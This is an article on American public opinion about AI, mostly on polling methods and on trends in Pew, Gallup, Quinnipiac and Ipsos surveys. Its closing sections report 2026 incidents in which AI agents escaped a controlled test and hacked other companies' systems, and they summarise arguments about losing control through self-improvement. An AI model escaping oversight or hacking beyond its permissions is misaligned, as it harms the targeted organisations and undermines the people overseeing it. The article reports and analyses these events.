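# Public opinion on AI: concern, danger and the belief that AGI is inevitable

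## How pollsters measure what people think about AI

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) means what ordinary people, as opposed to researchers and executives, believe and feel about the technology and what they want governments and companies to do. Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. Over half of the surveys dated from 2022 and 2023. Of the questions, 31% went only to people in the United States, 10% only to people in the United Kingdom, and fewer than 10% only to people in the Global South.

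Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys from 2026 for Our World in Data and found more people negative about AI than positive in every one. People disagree much more about what should be done. Some want to hold advanced AI back and some want development to continue. Many expect advanced AI to arrive regardless of what people want. How far a poll result on any of these points can be trusted depends on who answered and exactly what the pollster asked.

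### Who answers

Pollsters question a few hundred or a few thousand people and infer from their answers what the whole population thinks. This inference is most reliable when the people are chosen at random. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American survey organization, defines a probability sample as one in which the pollster draws people at random from a list that includes nearly everyone in the population, and nobody can volunteer to take part.

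Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes how Pew recruits and surveys a probability-based panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer surveys regularly. Pew takes a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's address file, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. It mails each household a letter with a small payment and invites the adult with the next birthday to join. For its survey of June 22–28, 2026, Pew sampled 4,069 panel members, and 3,488 responded, nearly all online and 126 by telephone.

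Pew's 86% response rate counts only people who were already on its panel. Of the people Pew first approached, 12% answered the recruitment survey. Of those it then invited to join, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who agreed were still active in June 2026. Multiplying all four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%, so even the best polls on AI rest on the small minority of people who are willing to take surveys. Unlike cheaper pollsters, Pew has a record of each person's chance of selection and of how many people dropped out at each stage.

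The cheaper method is the opt-in panel, which people join by signing up on a website, often for small rewards. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison, citing an extreme example in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its own panel, 3% agreed. Some opt-in respondents click through surveys for the payment, and Dreksler and colleagues cite a Pew finding that 4% to 7% of opt-in respondents give bogus answers that lean positive. Yet only 18% of the AI studies whose sampling Dreksler and colleagues could classify used probability samples, and 43% recruited people online without adjusting the sample to resemble the population.

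Pollsters of both kinds then weight their data. If people under 30 make up a fifth of adults but only a tenth of the respondents, each young respondent counts double. Pew weights by factors including age, sex, education, race, region, religion, party, internet use, and turnout and vote in the 2024 presidential election. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that pollsters know about and can measure, so results could still be skewed if, for example, people who enjoy online surveys are also more at ease with AI.

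### What the margin of error covers

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range around a poll figure that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence, which means that if the pollster drew many such samples, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure. For a simple random sample the formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

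where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of people. Pollsters quote the margin for p = 50%, where it is widest. With Pew's 3,488 respondents that gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 3,488), or about 1.7 percentage points.

Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for its 3,488 interviews, compared with about 1.7 for a simple random sample of that size. The difference is mostly due to weighting, which counts some people more than others and so makes the result depend more on who happened to be sampled. Statisticians call this inflation a design effect, which Langer Research, a polling firm, defines as how far the sampling variability differs from that of a simple random sample. Pew's margin implies a design effect of about 1.2, so its interviews carry roughly as much information as a simple random sample of 3,000. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a university survey of people who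 use AI chatbots and similar systems, reports a design effect of 1.37, which raises the margin for its 500 respondents from 4.4 points to 5.1.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the best-known poll on very advanced AI. The polling firm, Bryson Gillette, wrote it up in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The firm reached 2,000 adults by text message and through a panel, weighted the responses, and reported a margin of error of 2.2 points. That is the margin for a simple random sample of 2,000, with nothing added for the weighting.

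Two similar polls show how large the addition might be. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had 1,122 respondents and a margin of error of 3.9 points, where the formula alone gives 2.9. *AI Principles* (2026), a poll of 1,004 likely voters from web panels, had a margin of 4.7 points, where the formula gives 3.1. If the Future of Life Institute's poll lost precision at the same rate, its real margin would be about 2.9 to 3.3 points.

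An extra point in the margin of error hardly matters when 73% of respondents favour heavy regulation and 12% oppose it. Whether the sample is really random matters more. Bryson Gillette describes all its respondents as randomly selected, but a random draw from a panel represents the public only if the panel does. If the panel is made up of volunteers, the margin of error doesn't measure how far they differ from everyone else. According to PBS, a poll with no margin of error is a red flag, but a poll that reports one can still be misleading.

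The margin of error also doesn't account for people who refuse to answer, people the pollster can't reach, or badly written questions. Analysts can measure the total error in election polls by comparing them with the results. G. Elliott Morris' *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* covers 10,443 American election polls from 1998 to 2025. About 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, compared with the 5% expected from chance alone, and Morris concludes that the real uncertainty is roughly double the stated one. No vote reveals the true share of Americans who worry about AI, so analysts can't check those polls the same way, and doubling the stated margin is sensible.

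Margins of error are wider for subgroups than for the full sample. In Pew's June survey, they were 2.8 points for Republicans and 2.6 for Democrats. A change between two polls is subject to the error in both, so a rise from 50% to 52% may be entirely due to chance.

### Toplines and the main kinds of question

A poll's topline is worth looking for because it lists the exact wording of the questions, the percentage for each answer and, where the pollster has asked before, the earlier results. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) is the topline for the June survey. It shows that Pew randomized the order of the first two answers to one question and held some questions back, details that a news story would leave out.

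Pollsters can soundly claim that opinion has changed only if they have repeated the same question. Pew has asked its panel the same question about AI six times since 2021. The 2021 version had a short introduction that Pew later dropped, so the change between the first two polls is less certain than later changes. Our World in Data (2026) counts two YouGov questions among the few other repeated ones, one on losing work to automation and one on whether robots will surpass human intelligence. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of AI attitudes in the United States.

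Pew's repeated question offers a balanced choice. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. In June 2026, 37% chose the last option.

Pollsters use a concern scale to measure how worried people are about a possible harm. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's pollsters asked: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Someone can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely, so Roser goes too far in reading the combined 73% as people who believe there is such a risk. Respondents also can't express hope on a concern scale.

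Some polls ask people whether they agree or disagree with a statement. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the research group updated until January 2024, includes a Centre for the Governance of AI question from early 2023, in which 91% agreed that "Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a technology that requires careful management". The weakness of this format is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* notes that acquiescence is stronger among people with less education and less information, and stronger still when an interviewer is present. Pollsters usually address it by asking people to choose between competing statements.

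A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of several options instead of rating each alone. In April 2023, Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, unchecked development of AI or government regulation that slows it down, and 75% picked unchecked development while 21% picked regulation. This format makes people weigh the options against each other, but anyone who finds both silly has to pick one anyway or skip the question.

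An open-ended question doesn't give people a list of answers to choose from. When Fox News asked registered voters in May 2023 for their reaction to AI, the most common type of reply, at 16%, was fear or danger. Pew Research Center also asked people to explain in their own words what makes them concerned or excited, in *How Americans think about artificial intelligence*.

Open questions are the best guide to salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when nobody prompts them. When Pew asked voters after the 2008 presidential election which one issue had mattered most to them, 58% chose the economy from a list of options, but 35% named it when there was no list. Many people may likewise choose AI from a list of concerns without thinking about it when they vote.

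Some people have no opinion on a survey question until they are asked, and make up an answer on the spot. Survey researchers call these answers non-attitudes. Ipsos tested for something close to this in 2022 by adding an invented politician to a poll. Of the respondents, 6% claimed to know a great deal about the candidate and another 6% a fair amount. Many people without an opinion will choose "not sure" if a poll offers it. In Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026), between 16% and 30% of respondents chose it when asked about AI's effect on areas such as education and medical care. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 11% of the questions in their database offered such an option. Without it, made-up answers are counted as opinions.

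### What "AI" means in a question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, greatly exceeds the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks. Pollsters define these terms differently or leave them undefined.

Bryson Gillette's respondents read a description of two kinds of AI before they answered. "Expert-level AI", its name for something close to AGI, meant autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a scientific project from start to finish or treating patients as well as a specialist does. Superhuman AI meant systems that far outdo the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks and can design better AI themselves. Besides these definitions, respondents read that many AI researchers think the step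 from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks.

An earlier survey used a less demanding definition of advanced AI. In June 2018 the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) surveyed 2,000 American adults, partly about "high-level machine intelligence", which it defined as machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Because matching a typical worker is easier than matching a specialist, forecasts from the two surveys are not directly comparable. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes its poll as, to its knowledge, the first large public one specifically about AGI and superintelligence. The 2018 survey had already asked Americans whether they supported building something like AGI, though only as part of a wider questionnaire.

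Few poll questions are about AGI. Most of the items that Dreksler and colleagues catalogued are about AI in general, and the next largest group is about particular uses. When Pew began its series in 2021, it described AI as computer programs that learn tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, which is far from AGI. A respondent in 2026 who is "more concerned than excited" may be thinking of a chatbot that does a child's homework. If a campaigner or journalist cites that answer in an argument about AGI, the percentage is accurate, but it measures opinion about AI in general.

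Reporters sometimes swap terms for advanced AI. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* explains a poll question about delaying "super intelligence" as one about AGI, although people could want to prevent the first and accept the second. Pollsters also have reasons to keep their wording vague. Eileen Yam, a researcher at Pew, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Pew sticks to high-level attitudes with the general public and would not use a term like "algorithmic bias". Plain words get more people to answer, but pollsters then don't know which kind of AI those people had in mind.

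### Who asks, and who pays

The organizations behind the polls fall into a few groups, though many of them hire the same polling firms.

- Research centres: Pew, with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran its 2018 survey through YouGov as part of work supported by a grant from the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund.
- Universities: Quinnipiac, which polls by telephone; the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center; and Bentley University, the partner in a yearly survey by Gallup (2026).
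- News organizations: ABC News and The Washington Post, with Ipsos, whose October 2026 poll is the subject of The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*; The Economist, with YouGov, as in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026); and Fox News.
- Advocacy groups: the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Policy Institute, which favours caution and has used YouGov.
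- Industry: the consultancy Deloitte, which surveys consumers about technology and sells AI services, and Meta, which has backed public forums on generative AI that Stanford researchers analysed.

A sponsor can shape a poll's results through the question wording, which readers can check in the topline, or publish only some results without readers knowing what was left out. AI Impacts notes that several polls on its list, including those by the progressive group Data for Progress, come from organizations that may have an agenda and may decide whether to release a survey based on its results. Companies and political campaigns also commission polls on AI that they never release, so an unknown share of the polling is missing from the public record.

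## The Pew survey on concern about AI, and other polls repeated over time

Pew Research Center has asked its question about excitement and concern over AI in six polls, and the topline for its June 2026 survey lists all the results. Gallup, Quinnipiac and Ipsos have also repeated questions about AI, and their results for the past two years don't quite match Pew's.

### How Pew words the question

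Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

Pew shows some respondents the excited answer first and others the concerned answer first. Careless respondents tend to pick the first answer on a screen, or the last one an interviewer reads out, and swapping the order spreads this effect evenly over the two answers. Pew always puts "equally concerned and excited" last, since it makes little sense to someone who hasn't read the other two. Its position may slightly raise or lower the share of people who choose it, but this matters little for the trend as long as Pew keeps it there.

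The question measures the balance between concern and excitement, not the strength of either. Someone who is slightly uneasy and not at all excited counts as more concerned than excited, and so does someone who is terrified. Someone with great hopes and great fears goes into the "equally" group along with someone who hardly cares. So the 52% who chose "more concerned than excited" in June 2026 don't include every American who worries about AI.

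Pollsters get higher figures when they ask about concern and excitement separately. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), based on telephone interviews with 1,397 adults in March, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited. The total is 115%, so at least 15% were both. Pew found a similar overlap in June 2025 when it asked people to rate risks and benefits separately. In *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025), 57% rated the risks to society as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% rated both as high.

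Pew's question is about increased use of AI in general, not AGI. A person who likes the AI they have now could still dislike the prospect of more of it.

### The jump in 2023 and the plateau since

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
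| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the rise in concern happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and August 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, twelve days before the December survey began, so most Americans had probably not yet tried it or read much about it when Pew surveyed them. By August 2023 it was famous. That timing makes ChatGPT and the news coverage of it the most likely cause, but Pew's two polls aren't enough to separate their effect from that of anything else that happened in between.

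Hearing more about AI doesn't by itself explain the pattern. Kennedy and colleagues report that the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in 2025, but concern stayed level after 2023.

The gain in concern in 2023 came mostly from the middle group. "Equally concerned and excited" fell 10 points and "more excited than concerned" fell 5. These are net changes, so they don't show how many people moved in each direction. Some probably became less worried that year, while a larger number became more worried.

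Two changes in Pew's methods seem to have had little effect on the series. Pew dropped its 2021 introduction before the second poll, but concern was only one point higher in that poll, so the new wording probably made little difference, unless it offset a real change in opinion. Pew also ran the first three polls entirely online and has since interviewed some panel members by telephone, including 181 of the 5,023 respondents (under 4%) in June 2025. Even if their answers had differed from everyone else's by 20 points, the total would have shifted by less than one point, before weighting.

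Since 2023, concern has been 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. The margins of error show whether the last step is more than chance. They were 1.6 points in 2025, when Pew had more respondents, and 1.8 points in 2026. The two errors will sometimes add up and sometimes partly cancel out, so the margin on the difference is larger than either margin but smaller than their sum. Statisticians combine the two by adding their squares and taking the square root:

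margin on the difference = √(1.6² + 1.8²) = √5.80 ≈ 2.4 points

The 2-point rise is smaller than that. The formula assumes two separate samples, but some members of Pew's panel may have answered both surveys, which would make the true margin a little narrower. Pew also rounds its percentages, so the change before rounding could have been anything from about 1 point to about 3. Concern may therefore have risen slightly between 2025 and 2026, but the surveys don't establish that it did. The 14-point rise in 2023 was several times larger than any plausible margin.

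### Opposite trends among younger and older adults

The total has stayed flat since 2023 because two large changes cancelled each other out. The next table gives the share of each age group that was more concerned than excited.

| Year | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
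| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

From 2023 to 2026, concern rose 13 points among adults under 30 and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. Each group makes up between a fifth and a quarter of American adults, so overall concern hardly changed. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, focus on the rise and note that in 2026 a majority of adults under 30 chose the concerned answer for the first time. They don't discuss the drop among people aged 50 to 64, although it is almost as large and has continued through three consecutive polls.

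These changes by age group have wider margins of error than the change in the total. In 2025 the margin was 4.2 points for adults under 30 and 3.1 points for people aged 50 to 64. The smaller 2026 sample would widen those margins to roughly 5.0 and 3.7. If the 2023 survey was at least as precise as the 2026 one, the margin on the change over three years is about 7 points for the younger group and about 5 for the older one. The changes in both groups are well outside those margins. The 3-point rise in concern among people aged 30 to 49 and the 2-point fall among those 65 and over could both be chance.

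A group's average can also change without anyone changing their mind, because people move from one age group to the next. A quarter of those aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were under 18 three years earlier. If the share of the other three quarters who were more concerned than excited had stayed at 42%, about 94% of the newcomers would have had to be more concerned than excited to bring the group up to 55%. That isn't believable, so many young adults must have become more worried.

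The same reasoning applies to the older group. About a fifth of people aged 50 to 64 in 2026 were in their late forties in 2023, when concern among people aged 30 to 49 was 48%. Their move into the older group would have lowered concern there from 59% to about 57%, but it fell to 47%.

Older people who became less worried mostly moved to the "equally concerned and excited" group. Among people aged 50 to 64, the share who were more excited than concerned was 7% in 2023 and 8% in 2026. Among young adults, that share fell from 25% in 2021, the highest of any age group, to 11% in 2026. It also fell from 21% to 12% among people aged 30 to 49 and from 11% to 4% among those 65 and over.

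In Pew's June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, counting people who lean toward each party, were more concerned than excited about AI. Men (45%) and women (55%) differed much more. But in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Adding those who were somewhat concerned brings the figures to 89% and 78%, so the parties differ more in how strongly people feel than in whether they worry at all. Pew's question doesn't measure the strength of concern, so the two polls can't show whether this gap already existed in 2025 or Democrats have become more worried since then.

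### What people expect AI to do

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 panel members about the speed of AI and its effects over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, 2% too slowly and 19% at about the right pace, while 16% weren't sure. Opinion was more lopsided than on the concern question, which suggests that many people who feel as much excitement as concern would still like AI to advance more slowly.

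Asked about AI's effect on society, 40% expected it to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equal amounts of both, while 13% weren't sure. People were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, which 31% expected to be negative and 23% positive. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic on both questions, with 48% expecting a negative effect on society and 37% a negative effect on themselves, compared with 37% and 28% of people aged 50 and over.

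Another survey from the same weeks closely matches Pew's result for society. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) questioned 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20 and found that 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the United States over the next decade, while 17% expected a positive one. Annenberg asked about 10 years and Pew about 20, but their results agree to within 2 points. Because the surveys used separate samples, this is good evidence that neither result is peculiar to one panel.

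In February 2026, 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. About six in ten lacked confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure, while 3% expected AI to make it more secure. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49%, but Pew changed the wording of that question, so the size of the increase is approximate.

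Expectations about jobs have worsened. In August 2024, 64% told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. In June 2026, 71% did. Only 5% expected more jobs in both surveys. The share expecting fewer jobs rose most among adults under 30, from 61% to 73%, and they are now about as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64. Among people aged 50 to 64, it rose from 69% to 72%. Their general concern about AI fell over the same two years, so fear of job losses can't be the only influence on answers to Pew's main question.

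Other pollsters have found the same trend with different wording. Quinnipiac asks whether AI is likely to decrease the number of job opportunities, without giving a time frame. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's trend sheet (2026), 56% thought so in April 2025 and 70% in March 2026. Gallup and Bentley University ask about the next 10 years. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% expected fewer jobs, up from 73% a year earlier. Semafor reported that only 6% in the same survey expected more.

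People worry less about their own jobs than about other people's. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30% of employed people were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% in April 2025. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, suggested that people find it easier to predict a harder job market than to imagine losing out in it themselves. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a higher figure, 53%, but the June 2026 question covered anyone in the household, not only the respondent.

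YouGov's 2025 polls are a partial exception. Between March and a later poll that year, the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively rose, but the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell.

### Harm and good in the Gallup and Quinnipiac polls

Gallup and Bentley University ask people each year whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share choosing more harm was 40% in 2023, fell to 31% by 2025 and then rose to 39% in 2026. That 8-point rise is large compared with the margin of error on the difference, which would have been about 4.4 points even with only 1,000 people in each survey, assuming perfectly random samples. In 2026, 52% still chose equal amounts, and 9% thought that AI did more good.

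The share of people with some or a lot of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose for two years. It then fell from 31% to 27% in 2026, still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, it fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Gallup's age figures support what Pew found about young adults. The share of under-30s who thought AI did more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Young adults were therefore already becoming more negative about AI in 2025, when the public was less negative than in 2023. Under-30s went from 10 points below the national figure in 2023 to 8 points above it in 2026 in Gallup's survey, and from 10 points below to 3 points above in Pew's. Because the two surveys use different questions and panels, the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance.

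Quinnipiac asks a blunter question, whether AI will do more good than harm or more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, and offers no middle answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports interviews with 1,562 adults in April of that year. Of these, 44% expected more harm than good, 38% expected more good than harm, and 18% gave no opinion. Answers differed greatly by income, with 59% of those in households earning under $50,000 a year expecting more harm, compared with 30% in households earning over $200,000.

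By March 2026, 55% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 11% had no opinion. Quinnipiac reported a margin of error of 2.5 points for the first poll and 3.3 for the second, but only the second includes the design effect. A similar allowance would raise the first to about 3.1 points and put the margin on the difference at about 4.5. The 11-point rise in expected harm is well beyond that, but the 4-point fall in expected good is not. A good part of the change comes from fewer people having no opinion. Among those with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose 8 points, from 54% to 62%.

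Gallup's 39% and Quinnipiac's 55% differ mostly because over half of Gallup's respondents chose a middle option that Quinnipiac didn't offer. Results from different questions can be compared by their direction of change from year to year, but not by their levels. Gallup and Quinnipiac both found that opinion became markedly more negative between 2025 and 2026, while Pew's figure for concern rose by only 2 points.

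The polls probably disagree less than they seem to. A person who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could decide a year later that AI will do more harm than good, or that it will destroy jobs, without changing their answer to Pew. Half the public was already more concerned than excited in 2025, and Pew's question can't show whether they have become more worried since. Pew's results on jobs are consistent with this: between August 2024 and June 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose by 7 points, while concern rose by 1. Pew's stable results since 2023 are therefore good evidence that the balance between concern and excitement has settled, but weaker evidence that people's views of AI have stopped changing.

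In June 2026, Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% of the 4,531 adults they surveyed were worried about the increased use of AI, up from 68% when they asked the same question in 2023. Like Pew, Ipsos found that a large majority was uneasy by 2023 and that the share grew only modestly afterwards.

### Whether the warnings of September 2026 moved opinion

In the late summer of 2026, Americans heard unusually stark warnings about AI, many from inside the industry. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher publicly quit the AI company Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. Major AI companies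 were calling for a slowdown, and 69% of the people Ipsos polled had followed that news.

Pew's last survey was in June and Gallup published its results in July, so neither can show any effect. Ipsos comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In its poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, and 11% thought the effect was positive. The 39% was the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking the question in March. But each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin on the difference is about 4.2 points and the rise could be chance. Being the highest isn't strong evidence either, because if Ipsos asked every month and opinion never changed, September would still have had a one in seven chance of being the highest.

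Quinnipiac asked about harm and good again in September, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) describes the result as little changed since March. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives fell 2 points to 53%, while the share expecting more good stayed at 34%. The share expecting more harm could have fallen over the summer and risen again after the warnings, but Quinnipiac published nothing in between that would support this.

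YouGov, by contrast, published its poll of September 18–21 under a headline about concerns "rising quickly". In that poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so its result deserves less weight than Quinnipiac's on whether national opinion had changed. The two polls also asked different questions.

The Ipsos and Quinnipiac polls are too small to detect a change of less than about 4 or 5 points, so they could have missed a modest effect from the warnings. They would almost certainly have detected anything like the 14-point jump that Pew recorded in 2023. Most people had already formed a view of AI by September 2026, whereas many were first hearing about it properly in early 2023, which may be why the warnings had less effect.

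Quinnipiac's question is also a poor test of the effect of these warnings. Someone who starts to fear that AI could end humanity has no strong reason to change their answer about whether AI will help or harm them day to day. A question about catastrophe, asked before and after the warnings, would be a better test. YouGov has occasionally asked people how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was already rising in 2025, so a higher figure in late 2026 could be part of the same trend.

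## The view that advanced AI is dangerous and should be held back

People who want to hold advanced AI back argue that the people building it say they may lose control of it. They add that nobody should trust competing companies to stop in time, and that nobody could undo the worst mistakes. By September 2026, most Americans saw some danger to humanity from AI and had little trust in the people running the companies. In 2018, the public was almost evenly divided on whether to build advanced AI at all.

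### Opinion in 2018

The first large American survey on developing high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms the typical worker, took place in June 2018. The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 31% of respondents supported developing it, 27% opposed it, 29% neither supported nor opposed it, and 12% didn't know.

People were slightly less supportive of developing advanced AI than of developing AI in general. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 41% supported developing AI in general and 22% opposed it. Opinions on the two had a correlation of 0.61, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many people seem to view advanced AI much as they view ordinary AI, but slightly less favorably.

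The same respondents rated the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence on humanity, supposing it could arrive one day. Of these, 12% expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly human extinction, and 22% expected a bad outcome on balance. Another 21% expected a good outcome on balance, 5% expected an extremely good one, and 18% didn't know. Respondents who expected better outcomes tended to support building the technology more strongly, with a correlation of 0.69.

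The 12% is a share of people, not a probability. Each respondent picked a single outcome, so someone who gave extinction a 20% chance and a good result an 80% chance would probably have picked the good result. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2016 gave a probability for every outcome, averaging 9% for an extremely bad one and 27% for an extremely good one. When the center put both groups on a scale from −2 to 2, the researchers scored 0.08 and the public −0.17. Both are close to neutral, so the public in 2018 was only mildly pessimistic.

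On average, Americans also rated harm from AI among the least likely and least damaging of 15 global risks over the next ten years. Each respondent rated five of the risks, which included natural disasters and cyber attacks. The center suggested that people either didn't regard AI as a serious global risk or expected the danger to come later. The second explanation fits better with the 12% who feared extinction in the long run.

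No group had a majority in favour of building high-level machine intelligence. Among the adults YouGov interviewed for the center, 45% of those with programming experience supported it, compared with 23% of those without. Support was 39% among men and 25% among women, which is evidence against the claim, common at the time, that fear of advanced AI is found mostly among men.

Allan Dafoe, who directed the center and co-wrote the survey report, warned in MIT Technology Review's *Americans want to regulate AI but don't trust anyone to do it* that people could come to see AI development as illegitimate without a consensus behind it, and that a backlash could follow. Monmouth University's polls show that worry was growing before the warnings of 2026. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* reports that 55% of Americans told Monmouth in 2023 that AI could eventually pose an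 existential threat, up from 44% in 2015.

### The events before the polls of September 2026

OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and OpenAI disclosed the attack in July 2026. Within weeks Anthropic and Meta acknowledged that their own AI tools had also carried out hacks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let Congress switch off models that threaten the public. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, quit Anthropic on September 8. Hubinger gave his estimate in a public reply agreeing with Coxon. Days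 later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

### The argument as its holders put it

Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. He wrote that present models pose a low risk, but that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. According to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he traces the danger to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human input.

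People who worry about self-improving AI argue that staff can check the work of a model weaker than they are, but if that model designs its successor, and the successor designs the next one, the staff must at some point judge systems they no longer understand. Any flaw in the early models' aims may also pass to the later ones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a related point in September when he called for "extreme caution". He wrote that an AI system can be dangerous if it exceeds people at enough things, even if not at everything, and that it becomes harder to know how capable a system is as it overtakes people in more areas. Anthropic itself said in June that full self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?*

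Coxon explained in his post why people who fear a technology would keep building it. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly, so they try to get there first. If every company reasons this way, they all go faster than any of them would choose to, despite their staff's good intentions, and someone outside the race has to change its rules. Coxon thought that agreements between American companies had become more feasible since the Hugging Face attack, but that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

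The claim about irreversible mistakes makes the other two more serious. Engineers usually learn from failure. After an aircraft crashes, investigators find the fault and manufacturers fix the rest of the fleet. That method fails if the first serious accident kills everyone or leaves people with a system they can't switch off. So people who hold this view want developers to show that a system is safe before they build it, rather than promise to fix problems afterwards. They also consider the harm from waiting less serious because people would still get the benefits, such as a new cure, even if they came ten years late. This argument for waiting depends on the delay lowering the risk. Waiting could make things worse if a less careful country or company used the time to catch up.

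Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement, not the result of a calculation. The hacks support part of the argument, because they show that models can get past restrictions and do damage nobody ordered, but they don't show that models could cause human extinction. Anthropic's own safety assessment in August rated the risk of catastrophe from its models as low, but with less confidence than before, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*.

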